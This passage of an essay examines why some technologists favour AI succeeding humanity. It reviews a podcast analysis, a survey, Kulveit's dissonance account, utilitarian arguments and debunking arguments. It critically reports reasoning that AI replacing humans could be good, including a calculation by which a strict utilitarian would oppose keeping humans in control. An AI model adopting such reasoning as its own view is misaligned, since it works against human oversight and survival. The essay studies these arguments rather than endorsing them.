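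The eight statements in the table are famous because they are striking, so they can't show how often technologists give such reasons. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) gives a rough idea. It analysed nearly all of the first 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026, which include long interviews with many leading AI researchers.

Two language models separately summarised what each guest had said about the risks and effects of AI and broke it down into reasoning chains, each made up of a conclusion and its premises. A third model compared their work and settled the final version. The models extracted 1,943 conclusions from 364 guest appearances, and 209 of the conclusions were about existential risk. The models rated 87 of these as optimistic, 106 as pessimistic and 16 as neutral.

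Koçak and colleagues then had the models group chains that relied on the same causal story. Twenty optimistic chains and sixteen pessimistic ones concerned whether AI would protect humanity or succeed it. The table lists the stories most relevant to the idea of AI as an heir, and one about extinction that the researchers filed under a different question.

| Story | Rated as | Chains | Speakers |
|---|---|---|---|
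| AI makes humans obsolete and becomes the successor species | Pessimistic | 7 | 6 |
| AI protects humanity from other threats to its survival | Optimistic | 6 | 5 |
| AI carries Earth-origin life and human legacy beyond Earth | Optimistic | 4 | 4 |
| AI helps to spread copies of life, or a record of human knowledge, to other places | Optimistic | 2 | 2 |
| Machines outlast fragile biological humans | Pessimistic | 2 | 2 |
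| Competition favours artificial minds over humans | Pessimistic | 2 | 1 |
| Extinction by AI is less bad than extinction by a pathogen, because something interesting goes on | Optimistic | 1 | 1 |

Only four speakers argued that AI would carry life from Earth onward. Their chains make up about 4% of the 101 in the optimistic lists on existential risk. Adding the two chains about spreading copies of life brings the share to 6%. Even these six are partly about safety, since a civilisation on several planets can survive the loss of one, which is a reason to settle space whether or not machines inherit anything.

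Guests more often mentioned AI as a successor in order to warn against it. Two speakers who expected machines to outlast humans reasoned much like those who expected machines to carry life onward. Both groups said that machines can hibernate and repair themselves while human bodies are fragile, but only one group found this encouraging. The difference is probably whether the speaker thinks something of ours survives in the machine. The founder in the earlier example had to decide how much weight to give that.

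The speaker who preferred extinction by AI to extinction by a pathogen argued much as Sutton did. The speaker reasoned that an AI would probably wipe people out for some higher purpose, and something interesting could continue in the universe. A pathogen, on this view, might kill everything on Earth and leave too little time for anything more meaningful to evolve.

The count is limited evidence for several reasons. Two doctoral students accepted 196 of 200 extracted chains without reservation, but they were checking the extraction, not how the models grouped the chains. One interviewer chose the guests, and many of them don't build AI. The interviews also focused on what would happen and why, so guests had little occasion to say what they would like to leave behind.

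The main problem with the count of four chains is that people often don't state their values. The models had to infer 42.5% of the value judgements in the chains, compared with about 9% of the factual claims. A wish to live on through machines is the kind of value judgement that speakers leave out. Koçak and colleagues also grouped chains by causal story and deliberately ignored how the speaker felt about the outcome. Legacy motives could therefore lie behind many more than four chains without being counted. Koçak and colleagues make no claim about why speakers argue as they do.

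### The University College London survey

O'Donovan and colleagues' survey is much broader than the podcast. They emailed 99,516 researchers who had recently published AI papers and analysed 4,260 replies, about 4% of those invited. When an open question asked what one thing worried them most, only 3.4% of respondents named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%) and misinformation (8.8%).

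The other 96.6% would not necessarily accept extinction, since most of them probably think it is unlikely or far off. A successionist would also be unlikely to name extinction as a main worry, so the figure can't set even a rough limit on how many successionists there are. About 1% were most worried that people would lose their power to AI, which suggests that few researchers in 2024 were concerned mainly with who will be in charge.

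The survey report mentions no question about heirs, legacy or death. More than three-quarters of respondents worked in universities or research organisations, so the survey also reveals little about the company laboratories that build the most advanced systems. Opinions may have changed since 2024, as AI has improved a great deal.

### Stated reasons and real motives

The reasons people give for a view may not be what attracted them to it. A scientist who wanted to be remembered for creating humanity's successor would have good reason not to say so, because that sounds vain, while concern for the universe sounds selfless. The same doubt applies to Gaudí's disclaimers of glory. The statements in the table might therefore make cosmic value look more important to technologists than it is, and credit less important.

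It would be unfair to assume that every cosmic argument conceals a wish for glory. Sutton and Faggella have repeated their arguments in public for years, to audiences who mostly dislike them, and someone who only wanted later generations to think well of him could find an easier cause. Landymore's headline accuses industry figures of "secretly" hoping for the end of humankind, although most of those he names gave their opinions openly.

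Secondhand reports of private views are even harder to judge. Lanier's account of the "mind virus" may be accurate, but he is a critic describing people he doesn't name. He says that few people hold the belief, though those who do hold very influential positions.

Psychologists could find out more by surveying AI developers. The survey could measure legacy motives with the three short questions Zaval and colleagues used in one of their experiments. It could also ask whether respondents would welcome an AI successor if humanity died out, and whether it would matter to them that humans had built it. With as many replies as O'Donovan and colleagues received, the survey would have about a 90% chance of detecting a correlation as small as 0.05 between legacy motives and approval of a successor.

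The question about who built the successor would be especially useful because people can answer it without admitting to vanity. If developers with strong legacy motives wanted a successor only when humans had made it, that would be good evidence that their wish for a legacy affects their view. If they were just as happy with one made by another species, Page, Verdon and Faggella may have described their own motives accurately.

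## What else could explain the appeal, and would that discredit the view?

Legacy motives are only one possible reason some people like the idea of AI as humanity's heir. Four of the eight technologists compared earlier relied mainly on what would be good for the universe, which need not involve any wish to live on. Other writers have suggested that successionism comforts people who are afraid of what they are building, that it follows from an impartial ethics, or that it restates an old religious hope. Money and status might also play a part, and some people may have found the arguments convincing.

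### Comfort for people who build something dangerous

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, gives the most developed rival explanation in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*. He treats ideas much as a biologist treats genes, and asks why some of them spread, whether or not they are true. One reason is that an idea can relieve cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their beliefs clash with each other or with what they do. If many people feel the same discomfort, he argues, they will keep recombining existing ideas until some combination relieves it, and that combination will spread. He thinks people close to AI feel discomfort from five sources:

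1. Most people who make AI more capable know the argument that humans might lose control of much more powerful minds. They speed up the work anyway, and they also want to think of themselves as good.
2. People value their own skills and achievements, which superior machines would undermine. Even a safe transition can therefore feel sad.
3. A future without anything of value is dreadful to think about, so people look for beliefs that make it seem unlikely or less bad.
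4. People want to be on the winning side, which makes it uncomfortable to resist something that looks inevitable.
5. Centuries of useful inventions have taught people that progress is good, and warnings about AI clash with that lesson.

Successionism relieves all of this by making the builder a hero, putting him on the right side of history and promising a good future. More modest beliefs also help. Kulveit mentions some, such as that it is better for responsible people to build powerful AI first, or that the risk is low. He considers successionism a less common outcome.

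In his account, the idea that AIs are our children is one of several that make an AI successor look legitimate. Others are the comparison of prejudice against machines with racism, the claim that AIs are conscious or soon will be, and ideas that disparage humans, present succession as destiny or celebrate the victory of the strong. Kinship has no special place among these, but it may be unusually good at relieving the sadness of obsolescence, since a father who loses at chess to his daughter usually boasts about it, even if he may feel diminished when he loses to a stranger's program.

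The two explanations may therefore work together. Kulveit's account explains why people near AI would want some comforting story, but a low estimate of the risk would comfort them too. A wish to live on could explain why some of them prefer the story about children.

Kulveit says that the discomfort grows as very capable AI gets closer, both in time and in a person's social circle, but he gives no data for this. One reader of his essay thought that most successionists have no such discomfort to relieve, because they trust progress so completely that AI never frightens or saddens them.

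The psychology behind the account is also in doubt. In the standard test of dissonance theory, students write an essay arguing against their own view, for example in favour of a rise in tuition fees. The researchers remind some of them that they are free to refuse and simply tell the others to write. The theory predicts that the students who chose freely will change their minds more, because they can't tell themselves that somebody made them do it.

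Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran a test of this kind with 4,898 participants at 39 laboratories in 19 countries. They based it on a 1983 experiment that had only ten students per group and reported a very large effect (d = 2.40). In the new test, students who freely chose to write against their own opinion changed their minds no more than students who were told to. Students who wrote against their own opinion did shift more towards the essay's position than students who wrote about something neutral. In the Association for Psychological Science's *Multilab Replication Challenges Long-held Theories on Cognitive Dissonance*, Sleegers says that part of the result tends to support the theory's core hypothesis.

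That shift may have a simpler explanation. Someone who spends ten minutes thinking of reasons for higher fees may find some of them good. An engineer who often explains the benefits of AI to investors could persuade himself in the same way, without feeling tension.

An essay about fees is also a far smaller commitment than a career. The commentary *Cults, Conscripts, and College Boys* discusses research on military conscription and fraternity hazing, where people have invested much more. Engineers resemble fraternity members more closely than conscripts because they choose their work.

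### Impartial ethics and the growth of intelligence

*Suicidal Compassion* (2026), a guest essay in AI Frontiers, traces successionism to two moral outlooks that its writers think are unusually common in the AI industry. One is total utilitarianism, the view that people should maximise the total wellbeing of all beings that can feel. The other is accelerationism, whose supporters want to maximise intelligence, complexity and energy use.

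A utilitarian needs several premises to conclude that AI should replace humanity:

1. A being's wellbeing matters equally whatever its species.
2. Only the total matters, so creating one happy being can make up for losing another.
3. Some AIs will be able to feel.
4. They will get far more wellbeing than humans out of the same resources.
5. Humans and AIs will have to compete for those resources.

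Someone could accept the first premise, and so care about machines' suffering, but reject the second. Most people think it would be wrong to kill a contented man even if that made room for two happier ones.

The fourth premise comes from an old objection to utilitarianism. Critics imagined a "utility monster" that enjoys everything so much that a utilitarian would have to give it everything. The philosophers Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom take this possibility seriously for AI and call such a being a "super-beneficiary". According to AI Frontiers, they describe a compromise in which such AIs would get 99.99% of resources and humans the other 0.01%.

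This compromise might appeal to a utilitarian because it gives up very little total wellbeing. As an invented example, suppose the world has 10,000 units of resources, and each unit gives 1 point of wellbeing if it goes to humans or 1,000 points if it goes to AIs. The total is 10,000 points if humans keep everything and 10 million if AIs get everything. If humans keep one unit and AIs get the rest, the total is 9,999,001, about 0.01% below the maximum. A utilitarian who could choose the compromise would therefore have hardly any reason to want humans gone.

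A conflict arises when nobody can guarantee both. Suppose a law keeping humans in control would lower the chance of the AI future by one percentage point. On these numbers, the law would reduce expected wellbeing by about 100,000 points, ten times what humans would enjoy if they kept everything. A strict utilitarian would oppose the law even if human survival depended on it. According to the essay, such dilemmas may become real. The essay treats utilitarianism as a greater threat than accelerationism because it seems more common among the industry's leaders, and because its concern for wellbeing sounds kind, which makes it more persuasive and easier to advocate openly.

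Their evidence that utilitarians guide AI companies is mostly biographical. They list leaders and researchers who have shared a house with, married or worked with founders of effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. They concede that perhaps none of these people would endorse human extinction. They also report the Berkeley researcher Andrew Critch's estimates that about 10% of AI professionals are comfortable with extinction because they think AI will be morally better than us, and about 5% because they think it will be fitter. These estimates are only one man's impressions, but neither reason involves leaving something behind.

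Accelerationists and utilitarians would choose different heirs. An accelerationist would be satisfied with a brilliant machine that felt nothing. A utilitarian would consider that machine worthless and prefer a simple one in constant bliss, which wouldn't interest the accelerationist. Someone who wanted a legacy would want to know whether either machine carried anything of ours.

### Money, status and religion

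People who own shares in AI companies have an obvious interest in a story that makes AI look good. But customers and voters don't want to hear that humans should give way to AI, so promising cures for cancer would serve a shareholder better. Expressing radical views about AI can also harm a career. Soon after posting accelerationist opinions, Michael Druggan announced that he no longer worked at xAI, and AI Frontiers quotes him as attributing this to posts about his "stance on AI philosophy". A financial interest therefore explains optimism about AI much better than it explains successionism, though it might make people slow to question a view that suits them.

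People can gain status from opinions that hurt them financially. A programmer might impress people at a party in San Francisco by calling for a successor species, even if the same opinion would embarrass his family. If status attracts him to the view, we would expect him to express it more strongly to people who share it than in an anonymous survey.

The religious explanation is the oldest. In *Apocalyptic AI*, the religion scholar Robert Geraci (2008) finds that popular books on robotics and AI share three features with early Jewish and Christian writing about the end of the world. The writers feel alienated from the world as it is, long for a heavenly new one, and expect people to receive purified bodies to live in it. In the books on AI, the new world is virtual, and people enter it by transferring their minds into machines. Thelot (2026), in *The AI Apocalypse*, makes a similar case about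 Moravec and Kurzweil.

ThePrint's *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement—Apocalyptic AI* is an extract from a later book by Geraci, in which he argues that the promise of salvation through science and technology comes from Christian theology. He may well be right about many writers, since people who grow up in a Christian culture absorb its stories whether or not they believe them. But resemblance alone doesn't show that one tradition got its ideas from the other, since two traditions can also look alike because both are responding to the fact that people die.

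Geraci's features fit mind uploading closely but fit the idea of an heir less well, because the saved themselves live on in heaven. In the virtual world he describes, humans who have left their bodies live beside intelligent machines. In an essay published by the Social Science Research Council, Thelot also treats people who fear that superintelligence will destroy everyone as apocalyptic thinkers. The religious tradition may therefore explain why people on both sides expect a sudden and total transformation, but it doesn't explain why some of them look forward to humanity's replacement.

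### Accepting the arguments

Some people who believe that AI should inherit the future may believe it for the reasons they give. Matthew Barnett, a writer on AI, explains his in *A reflection on the posts I have written*. He draws on functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. He thinks a functionalist could hardly be confident that future AIs with cognitive abilities rivaling or exceeding those of the human brain would lack a rich inner experience. He also mentions preference utilitarianism, which holds that satisfying preferences is what matters, so an AI with preferences might matter morally even if its inner states differed from ours.

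These premises support caring about AI, but the case for replacing humanity needs more, such as the utilitarian's second and fifth premises. Still, many serious philosophers hold functionalist or utilitarian views, and a person may follow such views to an odd conclusion without a hidden motive. Utilitarians were arguing about the sum of happiness long before anyone could build a computer, so the wish for an AI heir can't have produced their theory, though it might make the theory more attractive to someone who has that wish.

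If Barnett believes AI has moral worth because he thinks it can feel, good evidence that it can't should change his mind. Someone who believed it out of a wish for comfort or a legacy would be more likely to look for another argument for the same conclusion.

### What would tell the explanations apart

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Legacy motives | More appeal among older people, the childless and those who feel they helped to make AI | One poll found people over 40 slightly less hostile to AI; nothing on the childless |
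| Relief of tension | More appeal among builders who rate the risk high than among builders who rate it low | No direct test; doubts about the underlying psychology |
| Utilitarian impartiality | Indifference to who made the successor, and no interest in one that can't feel | Critch's estimate and public statements |
| Growth of intelligence | Approval of a brilliant successor that feels nothing | Critch's estimate and public statements |
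| Money | More appeal among people with more shares, fading once they sell | No direct test; one man lost his job after voicing the view |
| Status | Stronger statements to like-minded listeners than in anonymous answers | None |
| Religious inheritance | Hopes for a new world and a new body alongside the view, and less appeal in cultures without apocalyptic religion | Similar themes in popular books on AI |
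| Persuasion | People give up the view when a premise fails | None |

None of the predictions has been properly tested, and the evidence for some is only loosely related. The poll about age asked whether AI was bad for society, not whether it should be humanity's heir. Enthusiasm among young engineers would not refute the legacy explanation, because the participants in Zha and colleagues' survey were 25 on average and most wanted to leave something behind.

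The prediction about childless people depends on the doubtful assumption that children satisfy the wish for a legacy, so people without them look for something else. Raphael, the father in the Israeli interviews, still wanted to write books. Having children might also make someone more interested in the distant future and in any heir who could look after it.

The closest cultural evidence on the religious explanation is Mou and colleagues' Chinese survey, in which the group that most accepted digital immortality also held the strongest Buddhist and Daoist beliefs. This counts a little against the idea that the appeal comes only from Jewish and Christian writing, but the participants were thinking about their own survival, not about an heir.

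The prediction about authorship is the hardest to test, because the engineers who feel that they helped to make AI are often the ones who might be uneasy about it. To distinguish authorship from relief of tension, researchers could also ask each engineer how dangerous they think AI is. Suppose that 10% of people outside the industry like the idea of an AI heir. If authorship explains the appeal, the figure might be 20% among engineers, whether they think AI is safe or dangerous. If relief of tension explains it, the figure might be 10% among engineers who think AI is safe and 20% among those who think it is dangerous.

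The second pattern could also appear without anybody changing their mind. Suppose a company has 1,000 engineers who think AI is very dangerous, and 50 of them would accept a successor. If half of the other 950 resign in protest and none of the 50 do, the company has 525 of these engineers left, and the share who would accept a successor has risen from 5% to nearly 10%. Researchers would have to follow the same people for years, including those who left, to tell whether engineers had adopted the idea for comfort or those who rejected it had resigned.

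In O'Donovan and colleagues' survey, both impatience and fear were more common among researchers who thought artificial general intelligence inevitable, which hints at the tension Kulveit describes. But the survey included no questions about successors, and the impatient researchers may not have been the same people as the fearful ones.

### When a motive discredits a belief

If the tests favoured one of the psychological explanations, successionists could reply that this is irrelevant. A man who calls a bridge unsafe because he hates its engineer may still be right. Rejecting a claim merely because of its origin is the genetic fallacy, and anyone who thinks that AI should not replace us still has to answer the successionists' arguments.

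A more careful argument avoids the fallacy. The philosopher François Jaquet, in *A Debunking Argument Against Speciesism*, uses the example of a pill that makes anyone who takes it believe that Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Napoleon did lose, but someone who found out that he believed it only because of the pill should suspend judgement until he had checked. Debunking arguments apply this idea to moral beliefs, and they have a standard form:

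1. Some process explains why people hold the belief.
2. The process would produce the belief whether or not it was true.
3. So the belief is unjustified, unless people have independent reasons for it.

The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified, which is weaker than saying that it is false. Suppose you think a moral claim has a 10% chance of being right, and that a careful person would accept it 60% of the time if it were right and 20% of the time if it were wrong. When you learn that one careful person accepts it, your estimate should rise to 25%. But suppose half of all careful people have a motive that would make them accept it either way. They would then accept it 80% of the time if it were right and 60% if it were wrong, so your estimate should rise only to about 13%. If everybody had the motive, it would stay at 10%. Exposing a motive can cancel the support that a claim gets from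 its believers, but it gives no reason to lower your estimate below where it started.

The second step seems plausible for the wish to extend oneself. A man who wants to live on through AI would want it whether or not a world without humans would be good, so his wish is a poor guide to that question. But generativity also includes care for later generations, and someone who cares about them has a reason to find out how things would go for them. If he discovered that the heir would feel nothing and help nobody, his concern should make him drop the idea. So a legacy motive undermines the belief more when it is a wish to extend oneself than when it is care for later generations.

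The first step is the weak point. Nobody has shown that legacy motives explain why even one well-known successionist holds the view.

Jaquet's own target shows how much evidence the first step needs. He wanted to debunk the belief that human interests matter more than the similar interests of animals. He argues that most people think it wrong to harm animals unnecessarily but eat meat anyway, and that they hold the belief largely because it relieves this tension. This is the same kind of mechanism as Kulveit's, but Jaquet's use of it is awkward for critics of successionism, because many people would rely on the belief he targets to defend humanity against machines.

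Jaquet and Florian Cova tested this in three online studies. In the third, some meat-eaters read an argument that eating meat is wrong and others read about the health benefits of a vegetarian diet. Both groups then rated their agreement with statements such as "We should always elevate human interests over the interests of animals" from 1 to 6. Across the studies, those who had faced the ethical issue agreed more with such statements.

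Hill and Bertrand (2020), in *Why Do We Believe Humans Matter More than Other Animals?*, reply that the studies show only that dissonance strengthens the belief. They put average agreement at 3.8 to 4.2 for people who had faced the ethical issue, 3.6 to 3.8 for the other meat-eaters and around 2 for vegetarians. A vegetarian who only "rather disagrees" that humans should always come first may still think humans sometimes should. Something other than eating meat would have to explain that view, and the studies don't show that this other source is also unreliable.

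Jaquet anticipated part of this. He thinks the comparison group already felt some dissonance, since they also ate meat, and he argues that even a partial influence weakens a belief. But in his data, how often people ate meat correlated with these attitudes at only 0.17, which accounts for about 3% of the variation. Hill and Bertrand seem to have the stronger argument about what originally caused the belief.

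Their objection applies to Kulveit too. Even if he showed that successionism comforts engineers, the comfort might only have strengthened a view they had already reached by reading philosophy. A debunker would then also have to show that their reading was unreliable, which usually means answering the philosophical arguments.

### Two replies to Kulveit

Richard Ngo, another AI researcher, replied to *The Memetics of AI Successionism* that someone could write a very similar essay about AI safety. He also thought it bad form to analyse opponents' psychology before answering their arguments. He would have preferred separate essays on how ideologies spread, why successionism is wrong and why it spreads.

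Similar explanations are easy to imagine for the belief that AI is dangerous. One reader mentioned Tyler Cowen's suggestion that people enjoy feeling that they have a secret insight with enormous stakes. Another wondered whether great pessimism might be comfortable, since more bad news no longer hurts much and people can hardly blame themselves for failing to save the world. Safety researchers can also gain jobs and admiration from the belief.

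Kulveit partly agreed. He said he had some of the same concerns about the ideas of people who expect doom, and had notes for an essay on them, but that others had already covered the subject well for the same readers. He thought readers would miss the point of an abstract account without a case study, and that explaining how almost any ideology spreads tends to weaken it. He accepted that he could have used several examples instead of one.

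The comparison is fair as far as motives go, but one belief is easier to check than the other. Whether AI systems escape their makers' control is partly a factual question that incidents and experiments can help answer. No experiment can show that a universe of machines would be better than one with people in it, so motives can more easily influence that belief.

The second reply was that if beliefs are justified when a reliable process produces them, explaining beliefs almost entirely by the comfort they bring threatens to undermine nearly all of them. The reader who made it thought that most serious people reach their views on AI mainly by reasoning about value and consciousness.

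Kulveit answered that he doesn't think most ideas spread because they relieve tension. People believe they should stop at red lights, for example, because the belief is useful and keeps them alive. Successionism, he said, doesn't help anybody predict events, change the physical world or cooperate. It also concerns subjects such as the foundations of ethics and the far future, where a clever person can find profound-sounding reasons for almost any position. He thinks people without philosophical training tend to adopt theories on these subjects that fit what they already believe. He added that almost no philosophers endorse the forms of successionism he had described.

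This answer protects most ordinary beliefs from his argument. His point about philosophers is harder to assess because it depends on what counts as successionism. The philosophers Shulman and Bostrom would give AIs almost everything but keep some for humans. AI Frontiers also cites the philosopher Matthew Adelstein, who has argued for handing control to "philosophically reflective" AIs, which is also different from wanting people to die out.

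Kulveit's answer also leaves his own moral beliefs about the far future open to doubt. If it is easy to find impressive reasons for replacing humanity, it should be just as easy to find them for keeping humanity going forever.

### The wish that human children inherit the future

Kulveit objects to successionism partly because most humans want their children to inherit the future, so replacing humanity would probably require force or trickery. He also argues that going extinct would betray the countless generations who struggled to bring us here. Minsky also thought that we owed something to the creatures who came before us, but he concluded that robots should carry on their work, so the same sense of duty can lead people to opposite views about who should succeed us.

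The belief that the future ought to belong to human descendants is at least as vulnerable to debunking as successionism. Parents who cared about their offspring left more descendants, and this would have happened whether or not the continuation of humanity was morally important. In discussing other philosophers' arguments about incest, Jaquet mentions natural selection as a process that does not track moral truth. People who hope to live on through their grandchildren, which Lifton calls the biological mode of immortality, also have a motive to believe that their grandchildren should inherit the future. If a wish for symbolic immortality discredits a preference for AI heirs, it also discredits a preference for human heirs that comes from the same wish.

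The AI Frontiers essay recommends Eigenism, which weights each being's wellbeing by how closely that being is connected to the person who cares. It allows parents to put their own children first. But a debunker could trace the theory's appeal to the same evolutionary history. An engineer who felt closer to his model than to strangers might also use the theory to favour the model, provided the model had any wellbeing.

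Kulveit's point about what most people want is better protected from debunking, because wishes aren't true or false. A woman who wants her granddaughter to live isn't making a claim about the universe that an evolutionary explanation could debunk. Her wish counts because the decision affects her and her granddaughter, and it would count just as much if psychologists could fully explain it. The interests of AI systems, if they have any, would count for the same reason.

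An engineer's wish for an AI heir counts too, whatever its cause. It may be reason enough for him to leave his papers and savings to an AI system, if the law allows. But taking away what other people want to leave to their children needs a justification that those people could examine, and his wish to live on doesn't provide one.
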